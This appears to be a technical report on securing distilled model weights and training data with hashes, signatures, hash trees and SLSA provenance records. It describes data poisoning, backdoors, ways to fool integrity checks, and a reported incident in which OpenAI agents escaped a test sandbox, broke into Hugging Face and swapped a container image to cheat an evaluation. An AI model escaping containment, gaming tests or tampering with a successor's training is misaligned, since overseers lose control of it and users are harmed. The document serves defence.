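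File checks can still help if they start early enough. If the laboratory had recorded the dataset's digest before the insider added the answers, the digest would no longer match. But if the data was poisoned from the beginning, perhaps because the teacher was already compromised, the laboratory has to rely on knowing where each example came from and on testing how the student behaves.

### Who might do it

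Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse, for example less intelligent or slower to run. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect with benchmarks, but it may be harder to detect in a distilled model. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text can weaken a student's other skills by accident, so a saboteur could pass off a similar loss as a side effect of distillation.

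Subversion makes the model serve the attacker's interests. Its mildest form is a consistent political bias, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays inactive until its trigger occurs. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a secret loyalty, where a model schemes for the attacker in all sorts of situations without needing a trigger, though they judged that models were not yet capable of this. For a student with 8 billion weights, a backdoor seems the more realistic danger.

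They consider nation-states the most likely attackers. A government has the resources to break into a laboratory or recruit one of its employees, though it risks diplomatic damage and retaliation if caught. Insiders have access and know where the monitoring is weak, but they risk prosecution. Terrorist organisations have less money and skill, which mostly limits them to poisoning public data. In the invented release, they might reach the web text used to pretrain the student's starting weights, but probably not the teacher's private answers. The remaining threat is a misaligned AI agent, which might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its goals.

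The list leaves out ordinary criminals because ransomware and theft pay better. Banerjee and Aarne do consider a fraudster who biases a model towards certain shares and trades on the result, but they doubt the profit would justify the effort.

### Why poisoned data comes first

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data above every other route. An outsider can poison pretraining data by publishing text and waiting for a laboratory to collect it, but can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Later training mostly uses private data, such as the teacher's answers, so an attacker usually needs inside access, but can then study the filter and write examples that get past it. Laboratories may also vet this data less carefully.

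Planting a backdoor can take very little poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The invented student falls within that range, although the number needed might be different for a model that learns from a teacher's answers. Among 10 million answers, 250 would be one in 40,000, and a reviewer who read 1,000 answers chosen at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one.

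A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned examples would force the attacker to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. By Banerjee and Aarne's calculation, the equivalent amount of text would still be only 0.00029% of the pretraining data for a very large model. But in the invented laboratory's much smaller dataset, it would be 2.5% of the answers, and the reviewer reading 1,000 of them would see about 25. The filter needs as much protection as the data, because anyone who disables it would again need to plant only 250 examples.

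This calculation assumes that the filter can recognise the poison. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another, an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the training data, because the model arrives at both by generalising from other examples. A high catch rate on known kinds of poison would not show that the filter can catch attacks like these.

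### Small edits to the weights

Direct edits rank lower because Banerjee and Aarne expect them to leave clear traces. Their examples are adding random noise, which they expect to show up in the validation loss, and setting weights to zero, which leaves the zeros in the file. Both are crude ways to damage a model, and somebody who wanted to change one behaviour would have no reason to use either. Since 2022, researchers have published methods for changing a single fact in a language model by editing a small part of the network.

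Suppose an edit affects the student only after a rare phrase. The laboratory measures validation loss on 10 million tokens, and the edit affects 100 of them. On those 100, the probability of the correct token falls from 60% to 0.1%, so the loss rises from 0.51 to 6.91. Averaged over the whole text, the increase is about 0.00006, too small to notice on a loss curve. If the phrase doesn't occur in the validation text, the loss won't change.

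The laboratory couldn't rely on the size of the edit to detect it either. If the student's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, one row of its output table contains about one in two million of its weights. Ordinary training can also change a model's behaviour a lot while barely changing its weights, as in the runs Zhao and colleagues tracked. A rule strict enough to catch a small edit between checkpoints would therefore also flag normal training.

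Banerjee and Aarne's claim therefore seems right for crude damage and wrong for targeted edits, at least if the laboratory looks only at loss curves and obvious patterns in the weights. A digest comparison would catch a targeted edit to a finished file as easily as it would catch random noise. Their ranking may still be reasonable for a laboratory that makes these comparisons consistently.

Quantisation rounds the weights, which removes some edits by accident. With steps of 0.1, raising a weight from 0.187 to 0.197 makes no difference, because both values round to 0.2. But larger changes survive the rounding, and an attacker can also edit the 4-bit file after the conversion.

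### AI agents with write access

Laboratories can end up giving AI agents access to much of the release pipeline by assigning them ordinary work. An agent that runs training jobs needs write access to the folders where it saves checkpoints, and an agent that repairs the data filter needs permission to change the filter's code.

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to figures that the company published in September and Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

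These figures don't show how many agents can write to model weights, but some probably can, given how much of the work involves AI. Other laboratories are moving in the same direction. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using coding agents daily, and that this usage would cost a customer more than $600 a day.

Anthropic's agents take too many actions for people to review them all. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those transcripts reach a person. It's unclear how many of the blocked actions would have done any harm, or whether any involved weights.

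### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the model hub Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off, and the environment was meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

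The agents were apparently looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. An agent can therefore threaten a release without meaning to harm it, if tampering helps with its task.

The agents also made a swap inside OpenAI, in an internal store of container images, which are packaged programs with the files they need to run. They got the store to keep an image they controlled under the name of a trusted one, so a machine that requested the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. The same kind of swap could affect model weights if serving machines requested them by name and didn't check their digests.

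Banerjee and Aarne thought that models probably lacked the intelligence and agency to attack a successor's integrity. The July agents replaced a trusted artefact, though they weren't trying to influence a successor. The earlier judgement looks out of date, at least on technical ability.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face reported finding no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications it hosts for users. It had also verified that its container images and published packages were clean. According to OpenAI, the agents did modify one private source-code repository, but the change never reached a release.

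Hugging Face's statement is reassuring, but its finding on models covers only public ones, and the company published it three days after the break-in, while it was still assessing whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. The agents had also found user credentials with write access to the platform. To find out whether its own files were changed, a laboratory with a model on the hub could download them and compare their digests with a copy of the record kept elsewhere.

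### Public cases of tampered weights

There seems to be no publicly known case of anyone replacing or directly editing a frontier model's weights without permission. The closest example Banerjee and Aarne give is a case of data poisoning. In 2025 a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence comes partly from the attacker.

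No cases are known, but some may have happened. A laboratory that doesn't compare digests could miss a targeted edit, and a laboratory that found one might keep it private.

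## Hashes, manifests and signatures

Comparing digests reveals a changed file only if the attacker couldn't also change the recorded digest, so a laboratory has to protect the record as carefully as the weights.

### What a digest guarantees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short digest. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, produces a 256-bit digest, which programs usually display as 64 characters. It processes the file in 64-byte blocks and combines each block with the previous result, so a change anywhere affects the final digest. In a plain text file, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit, yet their digests begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

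*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes two guarantees of a cryptographic hash function: it is hard to find an input that produces a given digest, and hard to find any two inputs that share one. The second guarantee protects against dishonest insiders. An engineer who could make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same digest could submit the harmless one for approval and ship the other, and every later digest comparison would pass.

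With SHA-256, finding two files with the same digest would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that made a billion billion attempts per second would need about ten trillion years. Matching the digest of someone else's file would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. These figures assume that nobody finds a weakness in the function. Researchers have found matching pairs for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so a laboratory shouldn't use them to verify weights.

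### Why the digest needs a signature

Suppose the engineer in the invented release puts the digest in a text file next to the weights. Anyone who can write to that folder can replace the weights, compute the new digest and overwrite the text file. A user who then checks the weights against the digest will find that they match. This check can still catch a damaged download, but not a deliberate swap. Gan and Ghodsi similarly complain that users have no certain way to verify the checksums on model pages.

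The laboratory can keep a second copy of the digest in a system that the engineer can't write to. This works well inside one organisation, because an attacker has to break into both systems. It is less practical for a public release, since every user would need a trustworthy source for each new version's digest.

With digital signatures, users need to obtain only the laboratory's public key in advance, and the same key works for every later release. The laboratory creates a pair of mathematically related keys, publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. A program uses the private key to compute a signature for a digest, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. Someone who replaces the weights can compute a new digest but can't sign it without the private key.

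Users still have to get the right public key, which often comes in a certificate, a file that ties the key to a name. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* instructs users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's services. An attacker who controlled all of those services could replace all three, although a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice. NVIDIA's packaged model servers automatically check downloaded files against checksums, but users have to run the signature check themselves.

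### Signing a whole release

A release has many files, and signing only the largest would leave the others open. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers them all with one signature. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. For the invented release, the signing program would work as follows:

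1. Hash each file in the bundle, including the 4-bit weights, the tokenizer, the chat template and the configuration. The program can divide a large file into shards and hash them in parallel.
2. List every file's path and digest in a manifest, in a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. Put the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. The statement has room for other information, such as a description of the model.
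4. Sign the statement and put it in an envelope together with the signature.
5. Add what a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and save everything as a separate file next to the model.

The signature is in a separate file, so it works with any model format and the laboratory can add it without altering the weights. To verify the bundle, a user's program first checks the signature and the signer. It then hashes the files on disk and compares each digest with the one in the signed manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on one of IBM's Granite models. Verification succeeds on the original folder, but deleting a small configuration file makes it fail, even though the weights haven't changed.

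Signing every file separately would leave some substitutions undetected. If the laboratory signed last month's tokenizer and this month's weights separately, somebody could combine them and both signatures would be valid, even though no reviewer had approved the combination. Red Hat gives this as a reason to sign the files as a group. A single digest for the whole bundle would also prevent this, but users would have to read every file to check any of them. The manifest lets users check only the files they need, such as those for one format when a hub offers the same model in two.

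A verifier also has to reject files that aren't in the manifest, because the serving software might load one of them. Harmless exceptions include Git's version-control files, which the signing tool skips, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the library that implements the format.

### Signing with an identity

A thief who steals a long-lived private key can sign any file with it until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, replaces the long-lived key with a temporary one tied to an account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training program would use the service.

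The program proves its identity through a login provider, using the identity of either a person with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account or an automated job. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links the temporary key to that identity and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The program signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that doesn't allow changes to existing entries. The signature file includes proof of the log entry, so users can verify the model long after the certificate expires.

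To check the signature, a user has to specify the signer's identity and login provider they expect. Otherwise an attacker could sign a replacement with their own account, and the signature would be valid.

If an insider signed an altered student model under the laboratory's identity, the signature would pass every check, but the public log would contain an entry that the laboratory hadn't planned. The log can't prevent this misuse, and it helps only if somebody looks. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity, and in October 2025 it was still developing a program to do this for them.

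Public entries are a drawback for unreleased models because a competitor could learn that a particular team had signed something and when, although the entries don't contain the weights. Twenty entries in a week would suggest a training run. The laboratory could avoid this by running a private copy of Sigstore or using its own key, ideally kept in a hardware device that signs without releasing the key. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) recommends keys or certificates for machines cut off from the internet, because identity-based checks have to reach Sigstore's public services.

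| | Public Sigstore | Private Sigstore | The laboratory's own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a verifier needs | Expected identity and login provider | The same, plus the laboratory's settings | Public key or certificate |
| What outsiders can learn | Who signed something, and when | Nothing | Nothing |
| What an attacker has to obtain | Access to the account or automated job | The same, or control of the private service | The key, or access to the device that holds it |
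| Who could notice misuse | Anyone who watches the public log | Staff who watch the private log | Nobody, unless the laboratory records each signature |

A private log also has no independent operator, so administrators who control both the certificates and the log could issue a false certificate and then delete its entry. For the hypothetical release, it seems sensible to sign the twenty checkpoints privately and the final bundle publicly on release day.

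### Hash trees

Checking an ordinary digest of a 16 GB file means reading the whole file. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets a user check only part of the file, because the parts are hashed separately and their digests are then combined.

Suppose the laboratory saves the student's 16 GB checkpoint as 16 shards of 1 GB each. A program hashes each shard, then joins the digests in consecutive pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the new digests until only one remains, called the root. The resulting tree contains 31 digests, but the laboratory needs to sign only the root. The table shows what happens if someone alters shard 6.

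| Level of the tree | Number of digests | Digest that changes | What a user needs to check shard 6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shards | 16 | Shard 6 | Digest of shard 5 |
| Pairs | 8 | Shards 5–6 | Digest of shards 7–8 |
| Groups of four | 4 | Shards 5–8 | Digest of shards 1–4 |
| Halves | 2 | Shards 1–8 | Digest of shards 9–16 |
| Root | 1 | Root | The signed root |

Five digests change and 26 stay the same, so after an authorised change to one shard, the laboratory has to rehash 1 GB of weights and four pairs of digests instead of all 16 GB.

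To check shard 6 alone, a user hashes it and combines the result with the digest of shard 5. The user then combines that result with the other three digests, one at a time, and compares the final result with the signed root. This involves reading 1 GB of weights and 128 bytes of digests from the rest of the tree. The digests can come from an untrusted source because false ones would produce a different root. If the laboratory kept the original tree, it could also find the altered shard by comparing digests from the root downwards and following the branch that differs.

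With only 16 shards, an ordinary signed manifest would do almost as well, since a list of 16 digests takes just 512 bytes. The tree is more useful when the parts are small. Gan and Ghodsi use blocks of 8,192 bytes, which would divide the checkpoint into nearly 2 million parts. A full list of their digests would take 62.5 MB, but a user could check one block with 21 digests, or 672 bytes.

Public logs use the same structure. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) explains that an auditor can confirm that a log contains a manifest without recomputing the whole log. For a log with a billion entries, this takes about 30 digests.

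Trees are less convenient for training data, because training programs shuffle it and the root depends on the order. For datasets, Gan and Ghodsi therefore use lattice hashing, which adds together the digests of the examples. The total is the same in any order, so the laboratory could confirm during training that the student was receiving the recorded 10 million answers. If the laboratory removed one answer, it could subtract that answer's digest without rehashing the others. However, an attacker might be able to choose several false answers whose effects on the total cancel out, so this kind of digest has to be longer than an ordinary one to be equally secure.

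### How long hashing takes

Early tests by Sigstore measured how long it took to verify Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model. Each test ran only once, so the speeds are rough. The last column shows how long it would take to verify the hypothetical teacher model at the same speed.

| Machine and method | Time for 14 GB | Speed | Time for the 800 GB teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual processors, without shards | 11.8 seconds | 1.2 GB per second | 11 minutes |
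| 48 virtual processors, 1 GB shards in parallel | 1.8 seconds | 7.8 GB per second | 1.7 minutes |
| 2 virtual processors, with or without shards | About 2 minutes | 0.11 GB per second | 1.9 hours |

At the speed in the first row, the 4 GB release would take 3.4 seconds. Sharding made no difference on the smallest machine, which had less memory than the model needed, so reading from disk was probably the bottleneck there. The teacher's time of 1.7 minutes also depends on storage that can supply 7.8 GB per second.

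Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, give a longer estimate of several minutes for a 100 GB model. They propose hashing on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, which can hash thousands of blocks at once. They describe hashing on ordinary processors as largely sequential, but Sigstore's tests suggest that sharding removes much of the delay. At the speed in the second row, 100 GB would take 13 seconds.

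Gan and Ghodsi also built a system that hashes weights on the GPU. They tested it on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Hashing the largest model took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. On one workstation GPU, their fastest method was between 11 and 269 times faster, depending on the model and the hash function.

SHA-3, a newer function, gained the most. SHA-256 gained much less, up to about 30 times on the same GPU, because many ordinary processors already have special instructions that speed it up. Gan and Ghodsi also compared their system with a program that hashes the weights in sequence, so its advantage over a machine with 48 virtual processors and sharded files would be smaller.

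The fastest hashing method reads the weights directly from GPU memory. A simpler one first copies them into a single block, which doubles the memory the model needs. Another produces a separate digest for each layer. It is usually slower, but when fine-tuning changes only some layers, it lets the laboratory confirm that the others stayed the same.

GPU hashing seems unnecessary for checking a 4 GB file before release. It makes more sense for large models that a service loads often and for checks while the model is running. The GPU computes the root of a hash tree, which differs from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file, so the laboratory would have to sign that root.

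### When to verify

A signature can reveal only changes made after signing, so the laboratory should sign early. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. Unless it also signs them internally, its signature can't show whether someone altered the weights earlier. CoSAI recommends signing both internally and just before publication.

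In the invented release, the training program would sign each checkpoint as it saved it. The conversion program would verify the checkpoint from step 18,000, quantise it and sign the 4-bit result. Reviewers would verify the whole bundle before testing it and record its digest, and the release program would accept only a bundle with that digest. The laboratory should also verify the teacher before using it to generate any answers. OpenSSF recommends checking a model whenever someone uses it as input for another model, uploads it to a hub or chooses it for an application.

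Each serving machine then has to check the weights as it loads them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* puts this check after the download and before the files reach the program that runs the model. It also describes a warning mode, which reports a failed check but starts the model anyway. This mode is meant for a short transition period and gives no guarantee of integrity. Only cluster administrators can change a team's setting, so that a careless team can't weaken its own protection.

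Even a check at loading can miss tampering if the CPU hashes the file and then copies the weights to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an attacker with access to the memory or the connection between the CPU and GPU could alter the weights after the check. Hashing the weights in GPU memory detects this, but not changes made later, while the model is answering requests.

The laboratory can repeat the check while the model runs. Spoczynski and Melara give an example command that repeats it every 30 seconds. If the largest speed-up that Gan and Ghodsi measured applies to their 26-second case, checking that 8.6 GB model once would take about a tenth of a second, or 0.3% of the interval. Serving software often rearranges weights in memory or divides them among processors, so the laboratory would have to compute the expected digest from a clean copy loaded in the same way. It should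 vary the timing of the checks, because an attacker who knew the schedule could restore the original weights just before each one.

### Trusting the machine that reports the digest

Repeated checks fail if the attacker controls the machine that performs them. A compromised server can report the approved digest without hashing anything. The laboratory could send a random number and ask for a digest of the number and the weights together, so that the server can't reuse an old result. But a server with 4 GB of spare storage could keep a clean copy of the weights, compute the correct digest from it and continue to serve the altered ones.

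Some processors can provide stronger evidence by isolating a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and using a key inside the chip to sign a report of what they loaded. If the isolated program both checks the weights and runs the model, the operating system can't substitute another copy after the check.

Spoczynski and Melara design their system around this kind of isolation in Intel processors. They don't trust the operating system, the storage or the network, but they must trust the processor, the GPU, the hash functions and the organisations that issue certificates. They warn that altered firmware, the low-level software built into a device, could produce false reports. Their GPU hashing works on current hardware. They list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities, which depend on an Intel technology for securely linking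 the processor to the GPU.

Sentry likewise assumes that the machine doing the check is secure. Gan and Ghodsi suggest that isolation on the GPU could relax this assumption, and note that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support it. In a laboratory without such hardware, periodic checks would still catch an attacker who can alter the weights but not the checking program. If the attacker had full control of the server, passing these checks would be weak evidence that the weights were intact.

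The verification software needs protection too. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends checking the signing tool's digest against an expected value before installing it, because an attacker could otherwise supply a version that approves everything.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows which key or identity signed which bytes. It doesn't show that the model is safe, and CoSAI states that it doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A student model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid signature. The same format can carry signed statements about how a model was made or how it scored on a test, but someone still has to verify those statements.

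An attacker who steals the key can sign anything, and so can a dishonest employee with permission to sign. CoSAI gives the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example of a leaked key, but the attack is better known for the malicious code that intruders inserted while SolarWinds was building its software. The company then signed the altered software itself, so a temporary key would not have helped. Similarly, an attacker could alter a model's weights just before the training program signs them.

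CoSAI also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if something goes wrong, which seems far too strong. A signature could clear a laboratory of blame if somebody else altered its model, but it could equally prove that the laboratory shipped the harmful version.

An old release's signature remains valid after the release is replaced. Suppose the laboratory finds a serious flaw in last month's student model and releases a new one. Anyone who can write to the serving machines could restore the old bundle, and it would pass a check that verifies only the laboratory's signature. The machines therefore need the digest of the currently approved release as well as the name of the signer.

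Conversion creates another problem, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the "verifiability gap" in the supply chain for quantised models. If the laboratory signed only the 16-bit student and a volunteer published a 4-bit conversion, users couldn't verify the smaller file with the laboratory's signature, because every digest would differ. The volunteer could sign the conversion, but users would have to trust the volunteer. The invented laboratory avoids this by making and signing the 4-bit version itself.

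Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, warn that templates and configuration files are often weakly protected even where developers routinely verify the weights. A signature over the whole bundle would reveal later changes to these files, but not anything harmful the signer had already put in them.

### Who signs models now

Tools for signing models are fairly new. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing library in April 2025, and the documentation for version 1.1.1, from that October, still labelled the software "alpha", an early stage of development.

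NVIDIA is the clearest case of routine signing. The company reports that it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. In its security guide for enterprise customers, however, NVIDIA says only that it has started to sign models in the catalogue and aims eventually to sign them all. The guide may be older than the report, or the goal may also include models from other publishers.

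IBM has signed all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it publishes on Hugging Face, according to its announcement of the models. IBM's *Signature verification* calls signing an experimental feature that might change in ways that break existing tools. *Granite trust, safety and security*, also from IBM, has since extended the verification instructions to models up to Granite 4.2.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype from Google and its model hub, Kaggle, in which the hub automatically signs each model during upload under the uploader's account and then displays its status. This requires no extra work from developers, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the format. But the protection starts at upload, so a file altered earlier on the developer's computer would still get a valid signature.

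It is hard to tell how many other publishers sign their models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three registries for other software, because earlier research had not established how common signatures were or whether publishers made them properly. No newer count seems to be public. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in the supply chain for open models, and they propose Sigstore as a remedy. All these examples concern published models, so they do not show how often laboratories sign the checkpoints they keep private.

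## Provenance records for a distilled model

A signature on the 4-bit student shows who signed the file, but not which teacher generated the training answers or how a program turned them into weights. A provenance record documents those facts in a series of linked attestations, each listing the inputs, settings and output of one step. Even when nobody has tampered with anything, these records are useful if the laboratory later finds a flaw in the teacher, because it can search them for every student trained on its answers.

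### What an attestation contains

The in-toto format, which OpenSSF's signed manifests use, also works for provenance. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a subject, which lists one or more files by digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. Two other fields identify the format version and the type of claim.

Programs match statements to files by digest alone, so renaming the student's weights doesn't break the match, and giving other weights an approved name doesn't create one. A statement can list digests of the same file from several hash functions, and a match on any of them counts. The specification leaves producers and users to agree on which functions are acceptable, so the laboratory has to rule out weak ones such as MD5.

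The in-toto format leaves open what a claim about production must include. A second specification, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), sets those requirements for ordinary software. It defines a build as the process that turns inputs into a finished file, and it grades builds by how hard their records are to forge.

### The SLSA levels and a training run

In 2023 Google proposed treating a training run as a build and its data as a dependency, meaning a file the build needs. SLSA would then need no special extension for machine learning. The table applies the levels in SLSA version 1.2 to the student's training.

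| Build level | What SLSA requires | What the laboratory would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Train without a record | Anything |
| 1 | A record that identifies the output by digest and describes how it was made | Have the training script write its own record | Anyone who controls the script can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted platform, not somebody's workstation, generates and signs the record | Have the cluster's job manager write and sign it | Somebody could interfere while the job runs |
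| 3 | The platform isolates each job, keeps the signing key out of its reach and lists every outside setting | Start each job in a fresh environment and allow no unrecorded logins | A platform administrator could interfere, or the approved code could do something harmful |

Level 1 mostly catches mistakes, such as a job that used last month's code. SLSA describes a level 1 record as "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, an employee would have to attack the platform deliberately to do either. According to SLSA, this should deter people who could lose their jobs.

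Level 3 would be awkward for many training jobs. An engineer who logs in to a running job to fix a problem could also change the weights, so the platform would have to block the login or record it as an input. A job restarted after a crash loads an earlier checkpoint, which has to appear in the new job's record. On-policy distillation also uses the teacher throughout training, and the teacher may run on other machines. SLSA lets a level 3 job call an outside service like this, but the guarantee for the student's job doesn't cover the teacher's server.

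A SLSA Build Level 3 record can't show that the training code trained the model. A script could download a finished model and copy it into the output folder, and the platform would correctly record that this script produced this file. An auditor would have to read the code to find out. SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, which the laboratory could use to require a second person to review the script.

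Each SLSA level applies to one build and not to its inputs, so a student trained at level 3 can have a teacher with no provenance record. SLSA's developers chose this rule because otherwise nobody could reach a level until every earlier supplier had reached it. The rule leaves out a lot for a distilled model, since so much of the student's behaviour comes from the teacher.

Adoption of provenance records has been slow. In 2023 Google recommended existing SLSA platforms for training that needed no GPUs or similar chips, which excludes training an 8-billion-parameter student. Sun and Evans (2026), security researchers at Dell, told an OpenSSF conference in October that AI models "remain outside" SLSA, in-toto and related frameworks. They described a pipeline that combines existing tools for tracking data, checking machines and signing files, and reported that it detected stages that were unverified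 or in the wrong order.

### A record for the invented student

The table gives a record for the student up to its approval. The digests are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Step | Inputs | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate answers | Teacher weights `a3f1`, prompts `5d02`, generation program `2c7b` | Temperature 1, random seed 4211 | Raw answers `c87e` |
| Filter answers | Raw answers `c87e`, filter code `19b4` | Keep correct answers only | Kept answers `e650` |
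| Train student | Kept answers `e650`, starting weights `72cd`, training code `0f9a`, container image `b31d` | 20,000 steps of 500,000 tokens, learning rate 0.00001, random seed 17, GPU model and driver version | Checkpoint from step 18,000, `4be7` |
| Evaluate student | Checkpoint `4be7`, test questions `d115`, test code `88c0` | System prompt that will ship, most likely token at each position | Mathematics 71%, programming 64% |

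A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The container image fixes the software environment. Each result that a later step uses is listed again as an input to that step, so a program can follow the chain. The test scores are tied to `4be7`, so reusing them for the checkpoint from step 17,000 would produce a visible mismatch.

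SLSA's provenance format lists input files as dependencies. It has one field for settings the engineer chose, which verifiers must check, and another for settings the platform chose, perhaps including the GPU model, which verifiers can trust. SLSA advises keeping the checked settings few, so the laboratory could put the learning rate and seed in a configuration file and record the file's digest. Logs go into a separate field for by-products. That field would also suit the text that the student model generates during on-policy distillation, because that text is hard to recreate.

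Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a similar list for any language model. It covers data, code, software environment, training settings, hardware, and the times and logs of the run. They would publish some settings only as hashes, which lets a laboratory prove later what it used without revealing it now. Outsiders couldn't re-run the training until the laboratory disclosed those settings. The list has no separate entry for a teacher, which a distilled model's record needs because the student can inherit traits that depend on which model generated its data.

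The record takes up a few kilobytes, but it is of limited use without the files. At about 4 bytes of text per token, the raw and kept answers would be roughly 40 GB each. With the teacher, the starting weights and the checkpoint, the laboratory would have to store about 900 GB, nearly all of it the teacher. If it deleted the raw answers to save space, the record would still contain `c87e`, but nobody could find out what the file had contained.

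A release program can confirm that all these records are consistent with each other and still approve the wrong model, such as a student distilled from last year's teacher. The program therefore needs a list of expected values, including the approved teacher's digest and the approved training code, and rules for which platforms may sign which records. SLSA recommends rejecting any record with an unexpected setting.

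### Links from the approved checkpoint to the release

Quantising the student produces a new file with a new digest, so none of the attestations for `4be7` apply to it. The conversion program has to sign another one:

| Step | Inputs | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantise student | Checkpoint `4be7`, calibration data `6e3b`, conversion program `a90c` | 4-bit format | Release weights `31d8` |

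To verify the release, a program hashes the weights and gets `31d8`. It looks for a conversion record with that output digest, takes the input digest `4be7` from it, and checks that the reviewers approved that checkpoint. It can then trace the records back to the teacher model. It will find no test scores for `31d8` until somebody tests the 4-bit file.

Merging works the same way but gives the new file several parents. If the laboratory combined the weights of a mathematics expert model and a programming expert model, the record would need both models' digests and the proportions, because a 70/30 mixture and a 30/70 mixture of the same parents are different models.

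If the conversion record is missing, the auditor has an approved checkpoint and a signed release but no evidence that one came from the other. The release could have been converted from a different checkpoint, such as the one from step 17,000, or from another laboratory's model. An auditor who knows the conversion settings can repeat the conversion and compare the result with the release. Otherwise, the auditor has to treat the release as a model of unknown origin, even if the laboratory documented the student's training well.

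A missing generation record is harder to make up for. The auditor can trace the student back to the raw answers but can't reliably tell from reading them which model wrote them. The laboratory might believe the approved teacher wrote them and have no way to prove it.

In both cases the auditor at least finds a digest they cannot trace. But if the training job also read a file that its record omits, every listed digest will match and the auditor will see no gap. This could happen even at SLSA level 3, which requires only "best effort" in listing dependencies. At 1,000 tokens each, the 250 poisoned documents in Anthropic's research would fill half of one training step out of 20,000. Comparing the total number of tokens with the size of the listed dataset might not reveal the omission, because an attacker could remove 250 ordinary answers to make room.

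For visible gaps, Tan and colleagues propose a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each artefact before it enters a trusted environment. In their example, a checkpoint from a public hub has no identified signer and uses a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists what is missing. If the checkpoint then tries to contact the internet during a trial run, the gate blocks it. They have yet to test the gate, so its false alarm rate is unknown. If it quarantined most harmless models, staff would be under pressure to make exceptions.

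### The Coalition for Secure AI's scheme

CoSAI, the industry coalition, bases its scheme on signed claims. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might give the model's score on a test. Every claim includes its maker's identity, and users decide whose claims to accept. An independent tester could therefore sign a property claim about the student without involving the laboratory. Users could then trust the tester on safety scores and the laboratory on training data.

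The scheme has three levels of maturity. In the invented release, they would look like this:

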